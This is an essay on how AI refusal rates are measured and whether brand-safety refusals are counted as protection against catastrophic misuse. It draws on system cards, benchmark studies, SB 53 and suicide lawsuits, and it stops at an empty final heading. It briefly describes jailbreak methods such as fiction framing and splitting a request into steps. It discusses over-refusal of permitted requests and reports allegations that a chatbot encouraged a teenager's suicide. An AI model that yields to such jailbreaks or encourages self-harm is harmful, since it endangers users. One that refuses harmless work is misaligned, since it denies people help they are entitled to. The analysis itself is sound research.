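# Brand-Safety Refusals and Protection Against Catastrophic Misuse in AI Safety Claims

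## What refusal statistics measure

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests. A user who asks for a nerve-agent recipe or a page of racial slurs will normally get a short apology instead. Developers test how reliably their models refuse and publish the results as percentages, most often in a system card, the safety document released with a new model. The basic figure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model refuses.

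Refusal percentages have become contentious because the tests behind them can range from erotic writing and hate speech to drug advice and biological weapons. Critics say that many of the refusals mainly protect the company from embarrassment, which they call "brand safety", and that counting them makes protection against severe misuse look stronger than it is. Others reply that ordinary refusals protect people too.

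### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained to predict text has no settled habit of refusing. Developers add that habit afterwards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's method, in which every safety-related training prompt belongs to a category, such as "Illicit Wrongdoing", "Erotic" or "Privacy", and each category has a written specification of safe and unsafe output. For supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by copying good examples, the researchers give a reasoning model each prompt with its specification and collect its reasoning and answer. Another model judges the answers, and examples with unsafe ones are discarded. The model in training is then trained on the remaining examples without the specification, so it has to learn to recall the rules on its own.

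Reinforcement learning comes next. The model answers many prompts, automated graders score the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Under OpenAI's older approach the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5 the company switched to a product of two scores:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *s* runs from 0 for a severe breach of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and *h* measures how helpful the answer is, also from 0 to 1. To illustrate with invented numbers, a detailed and dangerous answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0 scores 0. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but might score only 0.1 because it is unhelpful, while a refusal that gives its reasons and offers a lawful alternative might score 0.6.

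OpenAI made the change because refusal training had taught models to react to how a request sounded. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, twice for the same information about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. It supplied component values when the request read like a dry engineering problem, but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious. The researchers also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The newer method gave safer answers to dual-use requests, meaning those with both legitimate and harmful uses, and did about as well as the old one on openly malicious requests. A test made up entirely of openly malicious prompts would therefore have missed the improvement.

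As a side effect, the word "refusal" has become imprecise. A model with the newer training may describe in general terms how car thieves work without giving instructions, and OpenAI's graders count that as safe. Many of the figures people call refusal rates in 2026 actually measure how often responses are acceptable.

### From a usage policy to a percentage

The test starts from the developer's usage policy, the published list of things customers may not do with the model. Staff collect or write prompts that ask for each forbidden thing, and a grader marks each of the model's responses as acceptable or not. The developer reports the share marked acceptable.

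Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a typical refusal statistic, the "harmless response rate", which is the share of prompts where the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Anthropic measured it on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The grader for such statistics is usually another model. In the *Safe-Completions* experiments, a reasoning model compared each response with the rules for the prompt's category and had to label it safe or unsafe, with no "borderline" option. Roughly 9,000 prompts with four responses each required about 36,000 verdicts per tested model, far more than human reviewers could comfortably read.

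Some developers and researchers report the failures instead. The policy violation rate is the share of test responses that break the developer's own content rules, so a model that mishandles 30 of 1,000 prompts has a violation rate of 3 percent and a harmless response rate of 97 percent. The labels vary even within one company. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) used a metric called "not_unsafe", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "safe completion rate". Higher scores are better on both.

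The difficulty of the prompts is one of several choices that can change a refusal statistic considerably. OpenAI found that its older test sets no longer distinguished between models, because recent models passed nearly everything, so it built harder sets from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The company warns that error rates on these sets do not represent ordinary traffic. A model that scores low on a hard test can therefore be better than one that scores high on an easy test.

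The results also depend on how strictly the grader judges answers. Anthropic deliberately grades its harmful-request test conservatively to surface a wider variety of failures. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose for a drug and then described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's grading flagged many such answers for their procedural detail, including some that discouraged drug use. A drug-treatment nurse might well have found them acceptable. The percentage measures how closely the answers follow a company's rules, as its grader interprets them, and those rules are themselves a judgment about what counts as harm.

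Results also depend on where the model is tested. Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67 percent through the bare API and 99.53 percent in Anthropic's consumer app, where the system prompt (instructions the company places before every conversation) includes safety guidance.

A model that refused everything would score well on any of these rates alone. Developers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using prompts on sensitive subjects that a model should answer. Anthropic draws these prompts from the same 16 policy areas as its harmful ones. The two figures should be read together because a developer can usually improve one by letting the other get worse.

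Single questions also poorly reflect how people use chatbots, so some tests run whole conversations. Anthropic's policy experts write a persona, a goal and a set of tactics, and another Claude model plays that user and tries to steer the conversation towards harm. Each risk area has its own grading rubric, and Anthropic cautions against comparing scores between areas. A score of 90 percent on self-harm does not represent the same level of performance as 90 percent on biological weapons.

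### Jailbreaks, outer safeguards and uplift

Most of the prompts so far ask for the forbidden thing more or less directly. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help it has learned to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in fiction or spreading it over many innocent-looking steps. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tests for this by running ordinary safety prompts, then rewriting them with known jailbreak techniques and submitting them to the same system. Two systems with similar scores in the first round may differ greatly in the second, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats ordinary safety and jailbreak resistance as "related but separate system properties".

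Refusals are only one layer of defence. Refusals learned in training are a model-level safeguard. System-level safeguards operate around the model and include classifiers that scan requests and block some of them, account monitoring, and bans. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes layering trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and the offline detection and disruption of threats. But refusal tests usually examine the model with the outer layers switched off. OpenAI says it does this to make sure the model's underlying behaviour meets its safety bar.

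The limits of refusal rates matter most for the gravest risks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, has extra controls that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reserves direct access to Mythos for vetted users and relaxes some of the controls for them. An ordinary refusal rate therefore misses much of the protection against weapons misuse. It may understate that protection, and it is little evidence of whether the controls around the model work.

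Uplift is the help a model gives a malicious person beyond what that person could get without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison of how people perform a task with an AI model and with some baseline, such as internet access alone. A refusal rate does not measure uplift, and a model that refuses more often can provide more of it. A model that answers one weapons question in ten with facts from any undergraduate textbook provides almost no uplift, while one that refuses 99 in 100 might provide a lot if its single answer includes the step the person could not work out.

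Developers assess uplift separately. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has reached its "CB-1" threshold, meaning the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This judgment concerns what the model can do, and refusals and outer safeguards have to keep that ability from people who would misuse it.

### Where "brand safety" comes from

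The phrase "brand safety" comes from advertising and is older than chatbots. *From brand safety to suitability* (Griffin, 2023) traces how companies came to demand that social media platforms keep their advertisements away from content that would reflect badly on them. In the best-known episode, major advertisers boycotted YouTube in 2017 after their advertisements ran alongside terrorism-related videos. YouTube responded with automated checks on videos that could carry advertising. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an industry body, drew up a "brand safety floor" for content that advertisers broadly considered unsafe, and Meta said Facebook's content rules matched or exceeded it. By 2023 the industry had begun to talk of "suitability", a sliding scale that in theory fits each brand's tolerance for risk.

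A standard based on avoiding embarrassment flags a lot of harmless material. Griffin cites an investigation in which a YouTube video containing words such as "gay" lost its advertising, while an otherwise identical video without them kept it. Advertisers have little reason to object, since they lose almost nothing when some harmless videos are excluded. Over-refusal is the same problem in chatbots, but developers have a reason to care because a refused customer may leave.

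Griffin's history also includes a case in which commercial motives and public protection overlapped. In 2020, many large advertisers, encouraged by anti-racism campaigners, announced a boycott of Facebook until it improved its rules on hate speech. Griffin doubts that corporate and activist interests will generally overlap as they did then.

In advertising, "brand safety" means keeping ads away from other people's offensive content. Critics of AI safety claims use the phrase for a chatbot company's concern about offensive output from its own product, where one screenshot can become a news story. The label also implies a motive, which is hard to establish from outside because a refusal looks the same whatever the reason behind it. It is easier to ask who mainly benefits when the model declines.

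### Three kinds of refusal

Suppose a user asks for a crude joke about bodily functions and the model declines. The joke would have harmed nobody, and the internet has plenty like it. The refusal mainly benefits the company, so it is a brand-safety refusal.

When a distressed user asks the chatbot to agree that they deserve to hurt themselves, declining protects them from a possibly fatal injury. This is an everyday-harm refusal, a term that also covers refusing requests that would harm someone else, such as help with harassing a former partner.

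A catastrophic-misuse refusal occurs when a model declines to tell someone how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The answer could harm many people outside the conversation.

Dividing refusals into those that prevent embarrassment and those that prevent catastrophe leaves out the protection of distressed users, which is the purpose of much ordinary content policy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the 13 categories that the company's free content filter can flag. Some, such as sexual content between adults or graphic violence, fit the critics' description fairly well. But three concern self-harm, one concerns sexual content involving children, and two cover threats of violence against individuals or groups. None is specific to mass-casualty weapons. The nearest is "illicit/violent", for advice on illegal acts that involve violence or procuring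 a weapon, which would cover both a question about buying a handgun illegally and one about nerve gas. Since the filter exists to help other companies screen their own applications, the list is not evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes biological risk, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that all policy on less-than-catastrophic harms is public relations.

Many requests fit more than one kind. A racist joke about a named classmate would embarrass the company and also harass the classmate. Someone who asks for the lethal dose of a chemical may be suicidal, planning a poisoning, or writing a crime novel. Instructions for a homemade bomb might kill two people or sixty, depending on where it goes off. Every catastrophic-misuse refusal also spares the developer a public-relations disaster, so the definition of a brand-safety refusal has to depend on the refusal's main benefit.

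### A legal line for "catastrophic"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The state is still working out how to implement it, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that its choices will matter for AI governance well beyond California.

Under the act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one above a very high threshold of training computation, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

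- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is close to an uplift test in legal language, because a model that repeats what a library book contains does not create a catastrophic risk under the act.

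The definition does not exactly match catastrophic misuse. It includes a model escaping its developer's control, which is dangerous even if no one misuses the model. It also seems to leave out some serious misuse. The cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network seems to fall outside it, however great the damage.

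The words "single incident" exclude even more. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in thousands of separate conversations could contribute to more than 50 deaths and still pose no catastrophic risk as the act defines it. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The act lets them do so in a system card, where they also usually report how often the model refuses other kinds of requests.

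## The charge that content moderation is counted as safety work

Many of the loudest critics of grouping ordinary refusals with protection against catastrophe are people who think advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They want companies to do more safety work, and they say much of what companies now call safety work is content moderation, which keeps a product from producing offensive or embarrassing material.

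### Filters as "safety theatre"

Critics made much of their case in 2022, when image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E and the openly released Stable Diffusion reached the public. OpenAI banned users from generating or editing photorealistic faces with DALL-E and described the ban as a way to minimise risk. Critics thought such rules were mainly meant to protect companies from liability. They argued that a developer would block certain outputs on its own website but publish enough about the model for others to copy it, so the harmful ability would still spread a few months later and someone else would be blamed. A company that truly feared the harm, they argued, would not release the model at all. They called the filters "safety theatre", after the pandemic hygiene rituals that reduced the credibility of public-health bodies.

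They also objected to censorship itself. Censors use their power to decide what counts as inappropriate, and later generations often think they decided badly. Hollywood's Hays Code, the studios' old rules on film content, kept some anti-Nazi films from being made. At least one Chinese image generator refused prompts containing the word "democracy".

Objectors quickly pointed out that this argument did not explain what was wrong with any particular rule, such as one against slurs or violent threats. Pranksters had already got a remote-work bot built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to make violent threats, and the objectors took that as proof that some control was necessary. Critics answered that software cannot measure violence or offence directly and has to rely on crude signs of it. On TikTok, users got round the filters by swapping sensitive words for sound-alikes, so the content stayed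 much the same, while videos about sex education became harder to find. A chatbot that wrongly declines a request mostly wastes somebody's time, which is less serious than silencing a person by wrongly removing their video, and the critics conceded that for chatbots this was not one of their stronger points.

The critics' technical argument was better. A filter on a model's outputs doesn't change the model itself. If the model still produces something harmful, hiding it from the user doesn't fix the fault, and may make matters worse because outsiders can no longer see the failures. A severe fault could then go unrepaired until it caused harm, while everybody believed the model was safer than it was.

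Sceptics doubted that filters convince anyone a model is safe. They asked who would think Stable Diffusion safe but change their mind on seeing it draw a violent picture. Most enthusiasts already knew that people could misuse these models, and researchers who worked on extinction risk already assumed that output filters would not solve their problem. This answers the charge for enthusiasts and specialists, but not for legislators or journalists who see a figure like 99 percent in a system card. Neither side had evidence about what those readers conclude.

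The argument also fits filters better than most published refusal rates, because refusal training changes the model's own behaviour and doesn't just hide its output. But a jailbreak can still elicit the answer, and to that extent the critics' concern applies.

The critics also feared for their own reputation. When a company refuses to produce a nude image or a swear word in the name of AI safety, people who resent the refusal may come to despise the phrase, and then dismiss anyone who uses it to discuss human extinction. The evidence was a few mocking posts on Twitter. Doubters pointed out that posts with fewer than a thousand likes each don't show what the wider public thinks, and that extinction researchers and bias researchers had been quarrelling since long before image filters existed.

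The critics asked companies to use different terms for content moderation and for protection against catastrophic misuse, and to admit openly when a restriction exists to avoid lawsuits. They also suggested keeping objectionable material out of the training data instead of blocking requests, because users would find that less oppressive. This suggestion drew a sharp objection from within their own camp that hiding a restriction from people is a kind of deception, while a blatant one at least lets them see what the company is doing.

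### How the two kinds of work got mixed

The harshest explanation is that people mixed brand safety with "existential safety", the prevention of human extinction or something close to it, because doing so benefited them. On this account, safety staff at OpenAI blurred the two because it gave them more influence inside the company, and campaigners outside did so to win allies on the American left, which tends to distrust technology companies. The accusers listed other instances, including a US executive order on AI that they read as largely about discrimination. They offered no documents for the charge about OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check it.

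A more charitable explanation is that the practice comes from how researchers work. Researchers who worry that a future AI will escape human control cannot test that directly, so they run a small experiment on a present-day model and introduce the results by discussing the long-term danger. Psychologists who want to understand the mind similarly run tests on twenty undergraduates. Academics know how to discount the gap between the stated aim and the experiment. In AI companies, where researchers make many of the decisions, a "long-term safety" team can spend its time on toy problems without anyone finding it odd.

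The confusion may also be partly an accident of wording. Online platforms such as YouTube had long had "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with pornography and racism, while a separate community used "AI safety" for technical work on preventing human extinction. The two meanings became mixed once the same companies needed both kinds of work.

Other participants thought the overlap went beyond vocabulary. Claude gave the same justification for refusing to tell a stranger a sexy story as for refusing to explain how to make a plague. Anthropic had probably used similar techniques and teams to produce the two refusals. Anyone who wants opponents of corporate censorship to stop resenting AI safety must therefore either persuade the people working on safety to stop censoring or show that the tradeoff is worth it.

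The reply was that different people work on extinction risk and on content moderation. Researchers worried about extinction did develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, but other staff then used it for content moderation. The person who had argued for the overlap largely conceded the point about staffing but made a narrower claim, that companies immediately used nearly every practical result from the long-term teams for censorship. That seems right for RLHF, but it poorly describes research such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, which had hardly any practical applications at the time.

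Published methods support the claim about technique. OpenAI's training for GPT-5 uses the same scoring for erotica as for illicit wrongdoing, and only the written rules differ. The claim fits the outer safeguards less well, since Anthropic's extra controls on Fable specifically target biology and cybersecurity. Staffing is harder to see from outside. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Google had folded 90 percent of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team, but those were ethics staff, so their move is not evidence about researchers of extinction risk.

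Even if one method teaches a model to refuse both trivial and dangerous requests, that does not prove the critics right, because practice on the trivial ones might help with the dangerous ones. Some defenders of image filters argued in 2022 that learning to stop a model from producing certain pictures could teach researchers something about controlling models in general. The complaint that moderation is a distraction depends partly on that argument being wrong.

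### The fight over the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks use AI to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. He said most people who study AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for work to prevent it in order to kill that work. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, blamed people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion) who were good at navigating bureaucracies.

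These accusations do not fit together well, though both could be partly true. Yudkowsky thought the people working on bias had taken the word "safety" from the people working on extinction. The accusers of OpenAI's safety staff thought the extinction side had blurred the distinction for its own advantage.

Critics who make this charge have a clear reason to reserve the word "safety" for work on catastrophic risk. The post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* points out that developers can already meet the standard of not destroying the world, and that the difficulty lies in meeting it with a system powerful enough to matter. By that standard, a model's refusal to write slurs is irrelevant, however reliable it is.

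Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academic researchers, and later trust-and-safety teams, had always defined safe algorithms broadly. She said the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute was the one trying to narrow the term.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare the use of "safe" in AI with its meaning in safety engineering, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that field, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that the word has since expanded to cover milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing, and new kinds of harm. The critics would accept that much. But Fearnley and Habli count existential risk, along with systemic injustice, among the new kinds of harm, so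 by their account the critics who want to reclaim the word also helped stretch it. They take no position on whether the expansion was good overall.

Yudkowsky's camp tried a new term, "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody could mistake for content moderation. It never caught on widely. People who shared the camp's worry thought the term was too ridiculous to spread, and some were wary of it because they were not confident that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone.

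*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* has the same author as a 2021 thesis which noted that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" for technical work on extinction risk, and was more specific to it. More recently, a researcher told that author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". For that researcher, at least, "safety" again means the drastic scenarios, so Yudkowsky's side may not have lost the word for good.

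*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that where a field draws its boundary affects which researchers the public regards as experts and who gets a place in political discussions about AI. If content moderation counts as AI safety, for example, a content-policy manager can represent the field at a hearing on biological weapons.

### "Safetywashing" and its successors

A better-documented complaint concerns measurement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many safety benchmarks, or standard tests, simply reward a model for being more capable. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, from school mathematics to medical questions. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to a single number that captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71 percent.

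Ren and colleagues then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking on this capability score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated anything under 40 percent as low. For comparison, they note that math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college-admission tests, correlate at 81.5 percent.

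| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AIs) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
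| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resisting jailbreak prompts that people have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | not parroting the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A company could train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They point to Google DeepMind, which had reported a question-answering test called BBQ Disambiguated as a safety metric. The test's makers had included it only for comparison with their actual test of bias, and its correlation with capability was 76.8 percent.

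These numbers support critics of content moderation less than the title suggests. Scores on most of the bias tests, which belong to the kind of work Solana ridicules, did not improve merely because a model was more capable, and neither did scores on the jailbreak tests. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability does not make a test good, so the result does not vindicate bias research either. The weapons figures do support the critics' priorities, because more capable models knew more that could help a weapon-maker. Refusals and outer safeguards therefore had more to hold back with each generation.

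Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing. Research is labeled as safety work because well-known safety people produce it, companies want to look responsible when the public or regulators are watching, and academics phrase grant applications to suit funders who care about safety. These reasons are plausible and resemble the explanations for how brand safety came to be grouped with extinction, but the correlations cannot show which of the three caused it.

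Researchers have since found further trouble with safety scores. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. One of these, R-Judge, shows the model records of what agents did and asks which were unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged records that really were unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flagged). In R-Judge 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

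F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

That beat five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all of them were attempting to distinguish the two kinds of record. A refusal rate published without an over-refusal rate has the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues also found that the same 18 models ranked differently on three of the benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which gives higher scores to agents that complete less of a harmful task. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score ignores whether the model refused, so an agent that lacks the ability to finish a harmful task can appear safe. This might explain why one of the weakest models in the group came first.

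*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the complaint about refusal rates. It reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. Such a rate counts a vulgar joke and a working toxin recipe as one failure each. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those have a principled justification for their scale.

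Pass rates also ignore how often people ask. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Their data for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, show what this does. The model refused 97.8 percent of self-harm requests and 84.8 percent of requests for sexual content, which does not sound like a vast difference. But sexual requests made up 5.93 percent of real traffic and self-harm requests 0.05 percent. That works out at about nine unrefused sexual requests in every 1,000 messages, against roughly one unrefused self-harm request in every 100,000. (Yu and colleagues print a much lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from their own formula.)

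Weighting by frequency alone would move the total further in the direction the critics dislike. If requests for weapons help are even rarer than requests for erotica, they would barely count, and a company could improve its total most by refusing more erotica. Yu and colleagues therefore want to include severity too, with risk calculated as likelihood multiplied by severity. Someone then has to decide how many obscene stories equal one toxin recipe, and no benchmark can replace that judgment.

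### Three claims in one complaint

People who make this charge tend to conflate three claims: that the label is wrong, that the numbers are misleading, and that companies are misdirecting effort. Any of them could be true without the others.

The complaint about the label is a dispute over wording, and neither side has a clear historical claim to the word "safety". The best practical advice came from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group focused on existential risk: "If you’re talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." A company could follow it by renaming a chapter of its system card, which would not change how any model behaves.

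Whether the numbers mislead depends on what readers can infer from them. Even if everybody agreed that refusing racist jokes is safety work, readers could learn little about nerve agents from an average over both. A company that files both under "safety" but reports them separately, and describes the tests, has not misled anyone about its weapons safeguards. The claim that the numbers mislead is the easiest of the three to check, because system cards are public. Yu and Wang and their colleagues give good reasons to be suspicious, but they studied benchmarks, and a developer's own report may be better or worse.

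Misdirected effort would be the most serious of the three, but it has the least evidence. Showing it would take figures on how many people and how much money go to each kind of work, and the critics have not produced them. If different people do the two jobs, cutting the moderation team would not by itself move anyone to preventing biological weapons misuse. If one training method serves both, moderation may take very little away from the weapons work. The critics do have hearsay from well-funded companies behind the frontier, where an uproar over a possible jailbreak of a minor model left employees mildly disillusioned and inclined to see safety as unserious. That loss of goodwill could be real even if no researcher was working on the wrong thing.

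## The case for counting everyday refusals as safety

Defenders of everyday refusals need to show only that a good share of what critics dismiss as brand safety should count as safety. Some point to injuries that a refusal might have prevented. Others think offensive output exposes how little control a company has over its model, or that refusals protect ordinary users from accidents even if they barely slow an attacker. The defenders are not a unified group, and they disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophe is.

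### Refusals that prevent injuries

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him practical help. In their *First Amended Complaint* they plead design defect and failure to warn, which are product liability claims, so they treat a missing refusal as a fault in the product.

The most damaging allegations concern what OpenAI's own systems recorded. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Automated checks flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family also says OpenAI blocked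 conversations when users asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do so for self-harm. If this is true, it supports both sides of the dispute over brand safety, because it shows that refusals about self-harm matter and that a company put a refusal that spared it lawsuits ahead of one that might have protected a child.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had broken its rules, such as by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*.

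Both sets of numbers can be right. A test that grades one answer at a time would probably count each of the 100 referrals as a success, so the model could score very well even if the conversation as a whole went the way the family describes.

Both sides accept that Raine talked to ChatGPT about suicide, since OpenAI relies on the same chat history. No court has decided whether the conversations caused his death. California has grouped the case with similar suits over the GPT-4o model because they raise common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The grouping is not a finding against OpenAI. In August 2026 the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge let a similar suit over a teenage boy's death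 go ahead against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. That ruling rejected a free-speech defence "at least for now" and did not decide what caused the death, according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025).

In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states' examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, reinforcement of users' delusions, poor tax advice, and computer crimes committed by AI agents. These too are allegations, but they show a risk in the narrow vocabulary that critics want. A company that used the word "safety" only for weapons and loss of control would still face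 customers, parents and state officials who understood it to cover a child talking to a chatbot.

The Grok scandal involves less doubt about what the product did, because its output appeared publicly on X and nobody had to rely on a plaintiff's account of a private chat. In early January 2026, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them nearly undressed. Within weeks, X announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations into whether xAI broke the law.

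In 2022, critics cited OpenAI's ban on editing realistic faces as an example of safety theatre. Four years later, people used Grok for the kind of abuse that such a ban makes harder, which is awkward for those critics. They had also predicted that other developers would soon spread the same ability anyway, and they were partly right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, note in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that openly released models add substantially to the risk of sexual images made without consent. Still, finding and installing such a model is more trouble than typing a reply on X.

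Narayanan and Kapoor at first listed nonconsensual intimate images among the few things a model can simply refuse, but a reader changed their minds. A model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented, so it must either refuse all intimate images or make some abusive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor still think a blanket refusal to make nudes is justified despite its drawbacks. This refusal looks like prudery by the critics' test, since most of the refused pictures would have harmed nobody, but it also protects people who never used the product.

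Many researchers in AI ethics conclude more broadly from cases like these that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms people already suffer. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends a version of this view. If AI develops as earlier technologies did, they argue, then discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press are far more important than the catastrophic risks. They also distrust probability estimates for catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Researchers who fear extinction disagree with them about the odds, and refusal statistics can't settle that disagreement. Refusals also do little about most of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor list. A model that never writes a slur can still rank job applicants unfairly, because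 ranking applicants is an ordinary request.

Critics of the refusal figures can accept most of this argument. Few of them dismiss help for a suicidal teenager as public relations, and a company could satisfy them by reporting its self-harm figures separately from those for erotica and weapons.

They also reply, more sharply, that companies' safety categories track what the companies could be blamed for more closely than what injures people. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) reviews 17 sets of these categories, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Of the 144 categories with definitions clear enough to classify, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child who tells a chatbot that somebody is hurting them.

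Egal and Taskin then wrote five messages in which an invented child hints at harm, and sent them to six consumer chatbots. In one, the child mentions violence at home while asking for homework help. None of the 30 replies contained the open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. But when the child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, all six chatbots recognised the harm and refused. The chatbots did well when there was something to refuse. The study is small, and Egal and Taskin graded the replies themselves, but this pattern is plausible.

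Egal and Taskin conclude that the categories were built to classify "what a model might be blamed for saying". This goes a little too far as a claim about motives, because a definition that concerns output can still protect the user. For example, Meta's content filter flags responses that encourage self-harm, and such a response can contribute to a death. The better lesson is that a refusal rate is a poor measure even of everyday safety, because it doesn't count a chatbot's failures to notice that someone is in danger. The lawsuits and the Grok images are good evidence that everyday refusals are safety work, but they don't show whether the same models would withhold a toxin recipe.

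### Offensive output as evidence about control

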